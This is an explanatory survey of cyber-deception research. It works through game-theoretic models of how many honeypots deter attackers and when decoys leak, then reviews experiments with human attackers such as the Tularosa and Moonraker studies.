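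In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, real hosts and decoys send different signals, so the attacker learns which is which. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same signal, so the scan doesn't help him tell them apart. In a partially separating equilibrium, the signal changes his estimate of whether a host is real but leaves some doubt.

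In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) point out that a separating equilibrium can't exist if the attacker wants to tell real servers from decoys and the defender wants him to mistake one for the other. If real servers always looked old and decoys always looked new, the attacker would attack only the old-looking hosts, and the defender would gain by making a real server look new.

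### How many decoys keep an attacker away

Take the pooling case, where all hosts look alike and a share p of them are decoys. Let v be what the attacker gains from attacking a real host, and c what he loses on a decoy through wasted time, exposed tools or getting caught. His expected gain from attacking a host is

(1 − p) × v − p × c

This is negative when p is greater than v/(v + c), so a rational attacker stays away. The defender therefore needs more than v/c decoys for each real host. If v is 10 and c is 5, he needs more than two decoys per real host, which means decoys must make up more than two-thirds of all hosts.

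The targets that most need deterrence therefore also need the most decoys. If a real host is worth 100 to the attacker instead of 10, the defender needs more than 20 decoys for each real host. If a faster response doubles c, the attacker's loss on a decoy, half as many decoys are enough. An attacker with other options is also easier to deter. If he could gain 2 by attacking another company, and a real host here is worth 10, he leaves once his expected gain here drops below 2, which happens when decoys make up 53% of the hosts.

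The defender has to guess v and c, which depend on what the intruder wants and how much he fears exposure. If v/c could be anything from 1 to 10, the defender may need one to ten decoys per real host.

### When decoys leak

The threshold also assumes that nobody can recognise a decoy. Pawlick and colleagues call deception "leaky" if it gives off evidence that an imperfect detector can pick up. For example, defenders often run honeypots on virtual machines, and attackers have tools that look for virtual machines.

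Suppose v is still 10 and c is still 5, half the hosts are decoys, and the attacker has a detector that flags 80% of decoys and 10% of real hosts. Unflagged decoys make up 10% of the network and unflagged real hosts 45%, so an unflagged host is a decoy with probability 10 ÷ 55, or 18%. A flagged host is a decoy with probability 89%, well above the 67% at which the expected gain from an attack falls to zero. The attacker therefore attacks only unflagged hosts. His average gain per host examined is 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 5 = 4, compared with 2.5 without the detector.

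The same calculation for other shares shows that the detector matters most when the defender is relying on deterrence:

| Share of decoys | Attacker's gain per host, no detector | Attacker's gain per host, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 8.5 (attacks flagged hosts too) |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 75% | 0 (stays away) | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

With this detector, the defender needs more than nine decoys per real host to deter the attacker, up from two. But when decoys are rare, the detector is useless to the attacker, because most of the hosts it flags as decoys are real.

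These figures hold the decoys fixed, but in Pawlick and colleagues' game the defender can respond to the detector. It reacts to false signals and not to decoys as such, so the defender can avoid alarms by lying less. They too find that the attacker ignores both signal and alarm if one type of host is rare enough. In one example, the detector catches 90% of false signals and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. The attacker then ignores both if one of the two types makes up less than 9% or more than 83% of hosts. If that type makes up between 19% and 67%, no pooling equilibrium exists, and the defender has to mix true and false signals at random.

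Detectors that catch most lies but raise many false alarms lead to more honest signalling than detectors that raise few false alarms but miss more lies. The attacker does best when the two error rates are equal. Pawlick and colleagues' numerical results include cases where a highly accurate detector benefits the deceiver. When both sides randomise, each keeps the other indifferent between its options. The deceiver's strategy therefore depends on the attacker's payoffs rather than his own, and a better detector doesn't have to hurt the deceiver. But if the decoys never change, an attacker who uses his detector sensibly can't do worse than one without it.

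### The best number of honeypots

A defender may not want to deter every attack, because honeypots also collect information about attackers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, include this benefit in a model of networks that control physical equipment. The signal is how busy a machine looks. A real machine's work determines how busy it looks, but the defender can spend money to make a honeypot look busy.

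The model has two critical shares of honeypots. Below the lower one, the attacker attacks everything. Between the two, he attacks every quiet machine and some of the busy ones. Above the upper one, he leaves quiet machines alone and still attacks some busy ones. If all the real machines are busy, both critical shares equal v/(v + c).

In the main example, half of the real machines are busy. The critical shares are 12% and 28%, and the defender does best just above 28%. The attacker then attacks 80% of busy machines and no quiet ones, and the defender's average payoff per real machine is −17.9, compared with −30 with no honeypots. More honeypots would only add upkeep, because they wouldn't change what the attacker does.

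Deterrence stays incomplete in this model because making a honeypot look busy takes resources. If the attacker never attacked busy machines, the defender would have no reason to spend them. Any busy machine would then be real, and the attacker would want to attack it. The simple threshold leaves this out because it assumes that decoys always look like real hosts.

If 85% of the real machines are busy, the best share of honeypots is just under 19%, and at that share the attacker still attacks everything. The honeypots improve the defender's payoff only from −37 to −33.5, and all of the gain comes from what the defender learns about attackers. So the "optimal" number of honeypots may not deter anyone, and it depends on how much the defender values this information, which is hard to estimate.

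Xu and colleagues also prove that the two sides can reach the equilibrium by trial and error if each responds to how often the other has made each choice so far. In their simulation this took about 10,000 rounds. An intruder on a company network gets far fewer attempts, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to his first few choices.

### Making real machines look like decoys

A defender whose decoys give themselves away can try to make them more convincing, but imitating years of ordinary use is laborious. He can also make real machines look more like decoys, for example by leaving traces of honeypot software on a working server. In *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*, Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues model a defender who can spend resources to alter the visible features of real machines, decoys or both, which they call two-sided deception.

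Planting decoy-like traces on real hosts works best against cautious attackers. Suppose again that half the hosts are decoys and the detector flags 80% of them and 10% of real hosts, but now the attacker loses 20 on a decoy and gains 10 on a real host. Without a detector, he would stay away. With it, he attacks unflagged hosts and gains 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.5 per host examined. If the defender plants enough traces that the detector flags 70% of real hosts, unflagged real hosts fall from 45% of the network to 15%. Attacking unflagged hosts would then lose 0.5 per host examined, and attacking flagged ones would lose more, so the attacker stays away again without the defender adding or improving any decoys.

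A bolder attacker, who loses only 5 on a decoy, is harder to repel. Once most real hosts carry the traces, his best option is to ignore the detector and attack everything, but his gain still falls from 4 to 2.5. An attacker who never checks for decoys is unaffected by the disguise. If the defender disguises only the valuable machines, an attacker who notices the pattern can use the traces to find them.

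### Advertising strong defences

Deception takes information away from the attacker, but some information makes him less likely to attack. Suppose a break-in is worth 10 to him and each attempt costs him 4. Against a well-patched company he succeeds 30% of the time, so an attempt loses him 1 on average. Against a poorly patched one he succeeds 80% of the time and gains 4 on average. If half of all companies are well patched and none reveal which kind they are, an attempt on a random company gains him 1.5 on average, so he attacks them all. A well-patched company that can prove its strength, for instance with an independent audit, will not be attacked, whereas if it kept its strength secret it would face a 30% chance of a break-in.

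The proof matters because a poorly patched company would like to make the same claim. If companies can make it without proof, the attacker can't tell which ones are well patched, so he attacks them all again unless more than 80% really are. Above that share, attacking a random company is no longer worthwhile, so a false claim protects the poorly patched ones too.

Similarly, Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that a defender against terrorism prefers to make his allocation of defences public. In her model, the attacker sees how well each target is protected, and the defender is unsure which targets the attacker values. A secret guard can stop an attack on the target he is guarding, but only a visible one can persuade the attacker to go elsewhere or give up. The model excludes attackers who change their preferences after seeing the defences. It would be a mistake to advertise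 strength to such attackers, such as hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure system they can find.

### When silence or lying pays

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) compared truth, secrecy and lying. In each of two periods, the defender pays for either short-term protection, such as police patrols, or lasting defences, which keep half their effect in the next period. In the basic set-up, he can reveal his choice truthfully for free, keep it secret at a cost of 1 or lie about it at a cost of 2. The attacker doesn't know which of two kinds of defender he faces. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggested that the defender should always tell the truth if the attacker knows his kind and truth is the cheapest option.

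The defender's best choice depends on how much an attack costs the attacker. If attacks are cheap, he attacks whatever the defender says, and if they are expensive enough, he never attacks. In both cases the defender may as well save money by telling the truth. Silence and lying are worth the expense only when the cost of an attack falls between these extremes.

A defender can show strength by staying silent. In one example, patrols work twice as well for one kind of defender as for the other. At an attack cost of 4, the stronger defender pays to stay silent in the first period, while the weaker one tells the truth. The attacker can therefore tell that the silent defender is the stronger one and does not attack it in the second period. At an attack cost of 6, the weaker defender copies the stronger one's silence a third of the time, and the attacker attacks silent defenders 85% of the time.

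Lying helps a defender who wants to imitate someone else. In another example, patrols are expensive for one kind of defender, perhaps because voters dislike them. At an attack cost of 8, he builds lasting defences but claims to be paying for patrols, which keeps the attacker away in the first period. The attacker then finds out the truth, but by then the defences are strong enough to deter him. If the attacker never finds out what the defender did, lying can help the defender in both periods.

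Zhuang and colleagues say that such cases were "relatively rare and difficult to obtain" in their model, compared with how often people use secrecy and deception in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes full rationality and common knowledge. Their method also searched mainly for equilibria without randomisation, and they expect to find more cases if defenders can lie some of the time. The rarity therefore doesn't seem to be evidence that deception seldom works.

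### When the two sides' interests only partly conflict

Masking can't backfire against an informed attacker if his gain is always the defender's loss, but it can if the two sides value the machines differently. Suppose a factory has a payroll server, worth 10 to a thief and 4 to the factory, and a safety controller, worth 6 to the thief and 50 to the factory. If scans identify the machines correctly, the thief attacks the payroll server and the factory loses 4. If the two machines look alike, he picks one at random and the factory's expected loss rises to 27.

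Adding one worthless decoy that looks like the payroll server is even worse. The thief's average gain from attacking a machine with that appearance drops to 5, so he attacks the controller instead and the factory loses 50. A better plan is to leave the payroll server visible and disguise a decoy as a controller.

Hardening can backfire in the same way. Bier shows that a target can be too secure, so a defender might sometimes do better to throw resources away than to spend them on protecting it. The problem gets worse when targets have different owners, because each owner has a reason to push attacks onto the others, and together they spend more than a single defender would. The payroll department in the example might well buy that decoy, since it would not bear the losses from an accident in the factory.

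Whether secrecy helps also depends on how directly the two sides' interests conflict. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues imagine a police station that has one or two patrol units, depending on the day, to guard three districts. An attack on an unguarded district costs the police 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the attacker gains the same amount. On days with two units, the police can announce that they guard A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, which gives an expected loss of 1.5. If they instead put one unit in plain clothes on those days, the attacker always sees one patrol and can't tell which kind of day it is. He attacks A or B, which are both guarded on two-unit days, so the loss on those days is zero. On one-unit days the expected loss is 6 with or without the disguise.

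Guo and colleagues then changed one number, giving the police a reward of 8 for catching the attacker in C. The announced plan makes all three districts equally attractive to him. If he chooses C, the police now gain 0.5 on average, compared with zero under secrecy. They can ensure that he chooses C by guarding it very slightly less.

In simulations with 20 targets, Guo and colleagues blended exactly opposed payoffs with random ones. On average, secrecy beat announcement only when the opposed payoffs had a weight above about 0.93. They argue that this supports secrecy in practice, because many security problems are close to pure conflict. Bier doubts that many are, since terrorists also care about publicity and about how hard an attack is. The boundary is so close to pure conflict that small differences in payoffs could determine whether secrecy or announcement works better, and neither paper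 includes measurements of real attackers' payoffs.

A defender can also gain by telling part of the truth. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a ranger protecting two rhinos from a poacher. Each day, both rhinos graze either in the lowlands or in the mountains, each in its own pasture, and the ranger guards one rhino at random. The poacher gains 2 from an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her, loses 0.5 if she goes to an empty pasture, and gets nothing if she stays at home. The ranger loses 10 if a rhino is poached.

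Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands on 55% of days. If the ranger says nothing, the poacher expects to gain 0.05 from a trip to the lowlands, so she goes every day, and the ranger's expected loss is 2.75. The ranger could instead announce "lowlands" on 10% of days, always truthfully, and otherwise give an answer that fits both places. On the remaining days the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain nothing from a trip. If she stays at home on those days, the ranger loses 5 on one day in ten, an expected loss of 0.5. The poacher has to believe that the ranger follows this rule, which is why the example includes public records that she can check afterwards.

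This works because a pointless trip leaves the poacher worse off without benefiting the ranger, so the ranger loses nothing by helping the poacher avoid it. Rabinovich and colleagues show that such messages can't help the defender in a game of pure conflict, because the attacker can ignore them and do as well as before.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Most of these models end after a single attack, but an attacker learns something from every attempt. Sometimes he learns very little. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' examples, the attacker initially sees a 90% chance that the defender is weak. A failed attack lowers this to 88%, and a successful one raises it to 93%. An attacker who breaks into a host, however, may learn at once whether it is a decoy, and perhaps what other decoys from the same supplier look like.

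The 2020 deception game based on differential privacy is designed to limit what an attacker can learn over several rounds. Differential privacy adds random noise to answers so that the probability of any given answer barely depends on the truth. In the game, the defender randomises both the apparent number of systems and their configurations, and the attacker uses Bayes' rule to work out what is real.

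A parameter, usually written ε, sets the strength of the protection. A single answer can change the attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε, however cleverly he reasons. If ε is 0.5 and he starts at 50%, one answer can take him to 62% at most. These factors multiply, so five answers with fresh noise each time could make him up to 92% sure. A defender can avoid this by drawing each false answer once and repeating it, but he has to draw new ones when the network changes. The limit also applies only to the randomised answers, not to what the attacker sees after he has broken in.

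### When the two sides see different games

A signalling equilibrium requires a rational attacker, and both sides must agree on the share of decoys and know each other's payoffs. In a hypergame, each side instead acts on its own understanding of the game, and one side may not know all of the other's options. Zhuang and colleagues describe a missile defence model by Brown and colleagues in which the attacker doesn't know that the defender can hide anything.

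In a network where 75% of hosts are decoys, with v = 10 and c = 5, an informed attacker without a detector stays away. An attacker who has never heard of decoys thinks every host is worth 10, attacks, and loses 1.25 per attempt on average. His ignorance helps a defender who wants to catch or study intruders. A defender who only wants to be left alone would do better to announce the decoys, since 25% of this attacker's attempts hit a real host.

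The results differ in how much they depend on these assumptions. In pure conflict, the attacker can protect himself from manipulative messages by ignoring them, whatever the payoffs are. The deterrence threshold applies only if the attacker weighs gains against losses and the defender can estimate both. The calculations for leaky decoys also assume that the attacker knows how reliable his detector is. If he trusts it too much, he will pass over real hosts he should have attacked.

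A mistaken belief can also protect a network that has no decoys. If v is 10 and c is 5, an attacker who believes that 80% of the hosts are fake will stay away, so a rumour would be enough to deter him. But he can easily test the rumour. If it were true, three hosts picked at random would all be real less than 1% of the time, so an attacker who broke into all three would have good reason to stop believing it.

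## Experiments with human attackers

Researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) told three professionals that a network contained decoys when it had none. The professionals spent a lot of time hunting for the decoys and rated some real machines as fake with very high confidence. They never concluded that the warning was false, although a rational attacker could soon disprove such a warning.

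The three were a red team, professionals who test a network by attacking it with its owner's permission. Criminal hackers rarely volunteer for experiments, so the largest studies of how skilled attackers respond to deception have used red teams.

### Four attacks by one red team

The false warning was the third phase of a pilot that the researchers first published in *Friend or Faux* (2017). Ferguson-Walter (2022), who leads the NSA's research on deception for cyber defence, describes all four phases in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*. The same team attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The attackers had to map the network and copy out anything of interest while thinking aloud.

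In the first phase the team didn't know about the decoys. It concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable, which at the time were those running Windows XP. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network, but the team aimed 83% of its exploits at them. The many failures troubled the testers, who blamed their typing or their tools rather than the machines.

Before the second phase, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys and that the team had already fallen for them. The testers became more cautious but no better at identifying or avoiding decoys. They switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 machines, although both kinds included real machines and decoys. The warning therefore drew them away from the real XP machines, which were probably the easiest to break into.

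In the fourth phase, after the false warning, the researchers gave the team the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. The testers still found decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what set off the alarms. They avoided detection by sending no packets of their own and returning to slower, older methods.

Knowing that decoys existed seems to have helped the team little, while knowing how they worked seems to have let it evade the alarms but made it work more slowly. The evidence is weak because the study had only three testers and no comparison network without deception, and the same people took part in every phase. By the third phase they had good reason to believe the researchers, because decoys had already fooled them on the same network.

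### The Tularosa Study

The follow-up was much larger, with 139 professionals taking part. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes its design, and the 2021 paper by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reports the main results. The analysis covers 123 participants, because the researchers excluded two sessions with data or timing problems and one person who did not meet the selection criteria. Participants had worked in cybersecurity for eight years on average, including about four years of breaking into networks.

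Each participant worked alone for a day on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines and 130 user accounts. For about half the participants, the researchers added 50 low-interaction decoys, on which every exploit failed.

The researchers also varied what they told participants. About half received one extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network." Some of these people had decoys on their network and some did not. This two-by-two design produced four groups, and the control group had neither decoys nor a warning.

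Participants played a hostile group that already had a foothold. They had to collect as much useful information as possible without endangering future operations. The researchers didn't specify a file to steal because they wanted to see what participants thought was worth taking. This made the exercise more realistic but success harder to score, so the researchers had to infer it from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and chat messages.

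The table shows the four groups' results on some of the main measures. The alert counts come from Ferguson-Walter's (2020) dissertation, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, which analysed the same experiment. EternalBlue is a well-known exploit for Windows file sharing, and the researchers deliberately left several real machines vulnerable to it.

| Measure | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
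|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Intrusion-detection alerts, per person | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 |

Participants varied widely, and a few very active people could distort an average. The 2021 paper therefore used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks participants, to check whether one group tended to rank higher than another. It used chi-square tests for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone had tried to log in to a decoy.

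Participants with decoys on their network reported significantly fewer successful exploits (p = .011). They typed an average of 22.8 commands naming a real machine, compared with 32.0 for those without decoys, and sent 25% less data to real machines. Six of them copied out valuable files, compared with 13 of those without decoys, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

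The effect on detection was clearer. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. The first alarm came after 21 minutes on average without a warning and 12 minutes with one. Participants took more than two hours on average to first aim Metasploit, the most popular attack tool in the study, at a real machine. A defender watching the decoys would usually have had well over an hour to respond.

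An ordinary intrusion detection system also produced more alerts when decoys were present. The researchers ran it after the exercise, on recorded traffic. When Ferguson-Walter divided alerts by the amount of traffic, the difference between the control group and the group with decoys and a warning disappeared. So the decoys seem to have made attackers more visible mainly by giving them more machines to probe.

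Some of these results are weaker than they look. Several p-values fall just below .05, the paper tested many outcomes, and it omitted most nonsignificant comparisons for lack of space. A few printed figures are also inconsistent. For instance, the test statistic for commands against real machines corresponds to a p-value of about .03, but the paper reports p < .01. Ferguson-Walter's 2022 review says decoys reduced successful uses of EternalBlue by 65%, but the counts in the 2021 paper, 330 success messages without decoys and 200 with them, imply a fall of 39%, which was not significant.

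### Why decoys and a warning together had the largest effect

On most measures, the group with both decoys and a warning differed most from the control group. For example, 53% of the control group tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of the group with both. This is surprising because a true warning gives an attacker useful information, and a rational attacker could always ignore it.

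One reason seems to be that participants went looking for the deception. Those who were warned set off their first decoy alarm sooner and scanned the decoys more widely. They also aimed Metasploit at twice as many decoys, 3.4 per person compared with 1.7 (p = .004). "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception," one wrote. In the pilot, a more specific warning that there were decoys had made the testers slower and more careful. Ferguson-Walter thinks the vaguer wording in the Tularosa Study left too much room for interpretation.

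The warning may also have made people doubt real machines. Participants who received it took 175 minutes on average to aim Metasploit at a real machine, compared with 129 minutes for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = .072). Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. He reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

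The warning about deception gave people a reason to stop trying. Without it, participants who faced decoys tended to blame themselves or their tools and repeat the same exploit. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages for EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other three groups. Of the 30 participants who faced decoys and were warned, 11 tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the 30 who were not warned. Those who were warned were also less likely to describe their day as mostly a failure, perhaps because they could blame the deception.

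This would explain why the combination mattered. The decoys caused unexplained failures, and the warning gave attackers an explanation that also made them doubt everything else. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect in the 2021 analysis, even though some participants blamed deception that wasn't there, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy for a false warning to work well. The live network in the pilot had the usual mistakes and oddities, which the red team could take for signs of decoys.

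Warned participants might have recognised the decoys and left them alone, which would also explain the login figures. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reject this explanation because the warned participants kept setting off decoy alarms all day. These participants also misidentified 45% more machines than those who faced decoys without a warning, and in both groups over 95% of the errors were decoys mistaken for real machines. But the researchers counted an attempt to exploit a decoy as a sign that the participant thought it was real, so a participant who attacked a suspicious machine to find out whether it was fake would have counted as fooled.

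The evidence that a warning makes decoys work better is weaker than the headline result suggests. Many of the significant differences between the two groups with decoys are in what participants did to the decoys. The two groups reported similar numbers of successful exploits, 1.9 and 2.3 per person, and very few people in either group stole valuable files. It is safer to conclude that a vague but true warning didn't noticeably help attackers. This finding still matters because many people had assumed that deception must stay secret to work.

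### Dilution or attraction?

The Tularosa Study is hard to interpret mainly because the decoys doubled the number of machines from 50 to 100, but participants who faced them got no extra time. Some of the effect might therefore have nothing to do with deception. Fifty extra real machines with no exploitable flaws might have slowed people down just as much.

Decoys could draw attacks away from real machines in two ways. With dilution, attackers can't tell the machines apart and spread their effort over all of them, so decoys receive attacks in proportion to their number. With attraction, each decoy receives more attacks than a real machine, for instance because it looks easier to break into.

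The Tularosa Study results look like dilution, because decoys made up 50% of the machines and appeared in 52% of the commands that named a machine. The pilot results look like attraction, because decoys made up only 19% of the machines but received 83% of the exploits. On average, a decoy in the pilot received about 21 times as many exploits as a real machine, whereas a decoy in the Tularosa Study appeared in about 1.1 times as many commands.

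A defender relying on dilution alone would need nearly five decoys for every real machine to divert 83% of attacks. The pilot network diverted that share with fewer than one decoy for every four real machines.

But the pilot figure probably overstates how strongly the decoys attracted attackers. It is a count of exploits, and attackers often repeat an exploit that fails but have no reason to repeat one that works. Suppose attackers choose machines at random, but launch five exploits at each decoy they choose and only one at each real machine. Decoys that make up 19% of the network would then receive 54% of the exploits without being any more attractive than real machines. The testers' preference for Windows XP could account for much of the rest if many decoys appeared to run it.

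Even the 52% is uncertain. Participants typed 710 commands that named a decoy. If 60 people typed an average of 22.78 commands against real machines, as the paper reports, they typed about 1,367 such commands, and 710 is 52% of 1,367. Decoys may therefore have received 52 commands for every 100 against real machines, or about a third of the total. Alternatively, 22.78 may be the average for all machines, in which case commands against real ones fell by about two-thirds rather than 29%. The published figures don't show which reading is right, but decoys didn't receive much more than their share under either.

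Dilution can still help a lot. Reported successes in the Tularosa Study fell by about two-thirds, more than the half one might expect if half of an attacker's attempts go to decoys. The difference could be due to chance, or early failures could make later steps harder. A participant who breaks into a first machine may find an administrator's password that opens many others, and one who gets in late has less time to use it.

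The researchers considered an alternative design in which 25 decoys would replace 25 of the real machines, keeping the total at 50. They rejected it because they would have had to choose which real machines to remove, and could not have compared attacks on those machines across groups. They also noted that defenders normally add decoys to a network without removing real machines. Adding decoys is a reasonable way to measure what a decoy product does. To find out how much of the effect comes from deception, they would have needed another group whose network had 50 extra fully patched real machines.

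### False answers inside the computer

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested a different kind of deception, which starts after the attacker has a foothold. It used Moonraker, a program that intercepts commands on a Windows machine and can alter both what they do and what appears on the screen.

The participants were 59 employees of a technical company, 30 in the control group and 29 in the deception group. They were computer specialists, and 73% had no red-team experience. The researchers told them that they were evaluating a training course, showed them a 90-minute video on attack techniques, and then gave them two and a half hours for an exercise. They had to steal a list of running programs from a machine with software for controlling industrial equipment. This took six steps, and the deception interfered with the first five:

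1. The participant lists the machines on the network. Both groups saw four possible targets, but in the deception group the first and last were decoys.
2. He connects to one of them. A decoy falsely reported that the connection had succeeded.
3. He copies a program to it. On a decoy this failed with an ordinary error message. On a real machine, Moonraker substituted a different program under the same name the first time.
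4. He schedules the program to run. Moonraker delayed it by five minutes.
5. He copies the output back. Moonraker corrupted the file, though repeated attempts could produce a good copy.
6. He sends the file to an outside server. There was no deception at this step.

In the control group, 63% of participants completed the task, significantly more than in the deception group (p = .012). The paper's timing test implies that 28 participants succeeded in all, which would mean that about nine of the 29 people in the deception group did, or 31%. Successful participants in the deception group took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 minutes in the control group, even after the researchers subtracted the built-in five-minute delay. The fastest person in the control group needed 20 minutes, and the fastest in the deception group needed 64.

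Seven more people in the deception group sent out a file but had not done what the task required, and some probably believed they had succeeded. A thief who leaves with a corrupted file may not come back for a good one, so this kind of failure could help a defender more than an error message would. Afterwards, only 41% of the deception group thought the system had tried to deceive them, even though the researchers had just raised the possibility.

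Moonraker avoids one problem of the Tularosa Study, since both groups saw the same number of targets. The deception group had two real targets and the control group had four, but one was enough to complete the task. But the experiment combined decoys with several other tricks, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

The decoys' position in the list seems to have mattered a great deal. Across both groups, 97% of participants started with the first or last machine, where the decoys were. The decoys then held attackers by reporting a connection that didn't exist, and participants in the deception group spent 3.5 times as long on decoys as on real machines.

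The researchers barred participants from using PowerShell, a powerful command tool that comes with Windows, and disabled two other commands, because Moonraker could not intercept them. Participants could not use outside tools either. A real intruder who used his own software might have avoided many of the false answers. The low success rate in the control group led Shade and colleagues to conclude that future studies should use people with experience of breaking into networks.

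### Masking against people

Masking has done less well in experiments than in the mathematical models. Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues (2020) tested an adapted version of Schlenker and colleagues' method in *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*. CyberVAN is a test system that builds networks out of virtual machines. In each of five rounds, 30 participants scanned 12 machines, then chose one to attack and an exploit to use on it. Half the participants faced the optimal disguises and half faced random ones.

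The researchers gave every participant a table showing how many machines of each true type had each appearance, so participants knew about as much as the informed attacker in the theory. In one network, five machines appeared to run FreeBSD, but three were telephone gateways worth 6 points each and two were Ubuntu machines worth 5 each. Using the gateway exploit on one of the five would earn 3.6 points on average.

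Participants facing the optimal disguises broke in slightly more often but earned slightly fewer points. Neither difference was significant, and with only 15 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real one. It also had no group without masking, so it can't show whether masking helped at all.

The more useful finding is that people in both groups often preferred a certain success to a higher average gain, and so earned less than a perfectly rational attacker would have. In the first round with optimal disguises, the most popular target was a machine worth only 2 points that they were sure to break into. A defender who expected this could leave an unimportant machine undisguised so that it looks like a safe prize. But this would depend on the attacker's habits, and would carry the same risk as any other defence designed for a predictable opponent.

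Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) tested two-sided deception in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*. They recruited 48 people who had passed a test of basic security knowledge, some of them through an online job site. Each person attacked a simulated network of 40 machines, half of them honeypots, and gained points for breaking into real machines and lost points for breaking into honeypots. In one group, the honeypots kept their default settings, which reveal them as honeypots. In the second, the researchers made the honeypots look like real machines. In the third, they also made the real machines look like honeypots.

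Both kinds of disguise led participants to aim a larger share of their attacks at honeypots. Disguising the real machines as well did not help significantly more than disguising only the honeypots. Participants' scores, the closest thing in this experiment to a measure of the defender's loss, also did not differ significantly.

The design put two-sided deception at a disadvantage because it also made the disguised real machines less secure. Default honeypots are easy to break into, so the researchers gave real machines disguised as honeypots the same weakness. An exploit worked 80% of the time on a disguised real machine and 40% of the time on an undisguised one. A defender who only planted false traces of honeypot software, and kept the machine as secure as before, might get better results.

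Exploits worked 40% of the time on the disguised honeypots and 100% of the time on the default ones, so participants may have made more attempts partly because more attempts failed. The number of successful attacks on honeypots did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Where attackers go, and what catches their eye

Reeves and Ashenden (2025) studied how a warning changes an attacker's route in *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*. They gave ten security professionals a map of a simulated Active Directory network with 972 nodes representing users, computers and groups. Each participant planned a route from a few accounts under their control to the administrators' group. The researchers then told participants, falsely, that some nodes were decoys and asked them to plan again. Afterwards, the researchers worked out which routes would have passed through decoys placed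 by an algorithm.

Four of the ten could not give a specific new route. The other six chose slightly longer routes, averaging 7.7 nodes instead of 6.7, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .109). Six well-placed decoys would have caught every route chosen before or after the warning. With five or fewer, the algorithm's placements caught fewer of the routes chosen after the warning than of those chosen before it, so announcing decoys may be riskier for a defender who has very few.

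The interviews help explain how a warning can protect a real weakness. One participant was pleased to find an account called "T0 DEFAULT ADMIN USER" within reach. After the warning, he thought the name might be "awfully tempting to a pen-tester" and considered avoiding it. Others said they would look for the account's owner on LinkedIn, or buy the decoy product to see what its decoys looked like. Buying the product resembles the fourth phase of the pilot, in which the red team used the manual to escape detection.

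Reeves and Ashenden suggest that the four participants who gave no second route show that attackers may look for a softer target. The evidence is too weak to support this, because someone who fails to plan a new route in an interview might still continue a real attack. One participant also expected many attackers to carry on as if decoys didn't exist.

The Honeyquest questionnaire is a quicker way to test what attracts attackers, because nobody has to build a working decoy. Participants read a static report, such as scan results, that mixes real and deceptive items, and mark the ones they would attack. In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer and Achleitner (2024) used it to test 25 deception techniques and 19 real security risks on 47 people. When deception was present, participants were about 22% less likely on average to find a real risk. *Rouxii* (2026) has since adapted the questionnaire for an AI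 agent.

The result suggests that deception can distract people before they waste time on a failed exploit. But like the Tularosa Study, it does not separate dilution from attraction, because a trap also adds another item to the page. Participants also lose nothing by marking an item, whereas a real attacker can look again, run another scan or come back to something they missed.

### Short tasks, absent defenders and hired attackers

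Over half of the Tularosa participants said their usual jobs lasted a week or more, but in the experiment they had one day per network. With more time, they might have learned to recognise the decoys. A few identified one over the two days, but none appeared to use this knowledge to avoid others. Time pressure may also have made them noisier. Over 70% normally worked in teams, where a colleague might have noticed what they missed.

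The second day was meant to test whether the effects last. Participants attacked a new network under different conditions, and some who had faced decoys on the first day no longer did. In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter found that people who first met decoys on the second day became more frustrated, while the other groups became less frustrated. But most of the data from that day had not been analysed as of 2022, so the study provides little evidence about whether attackers who become suspicious on one network remain suspicious on the next.

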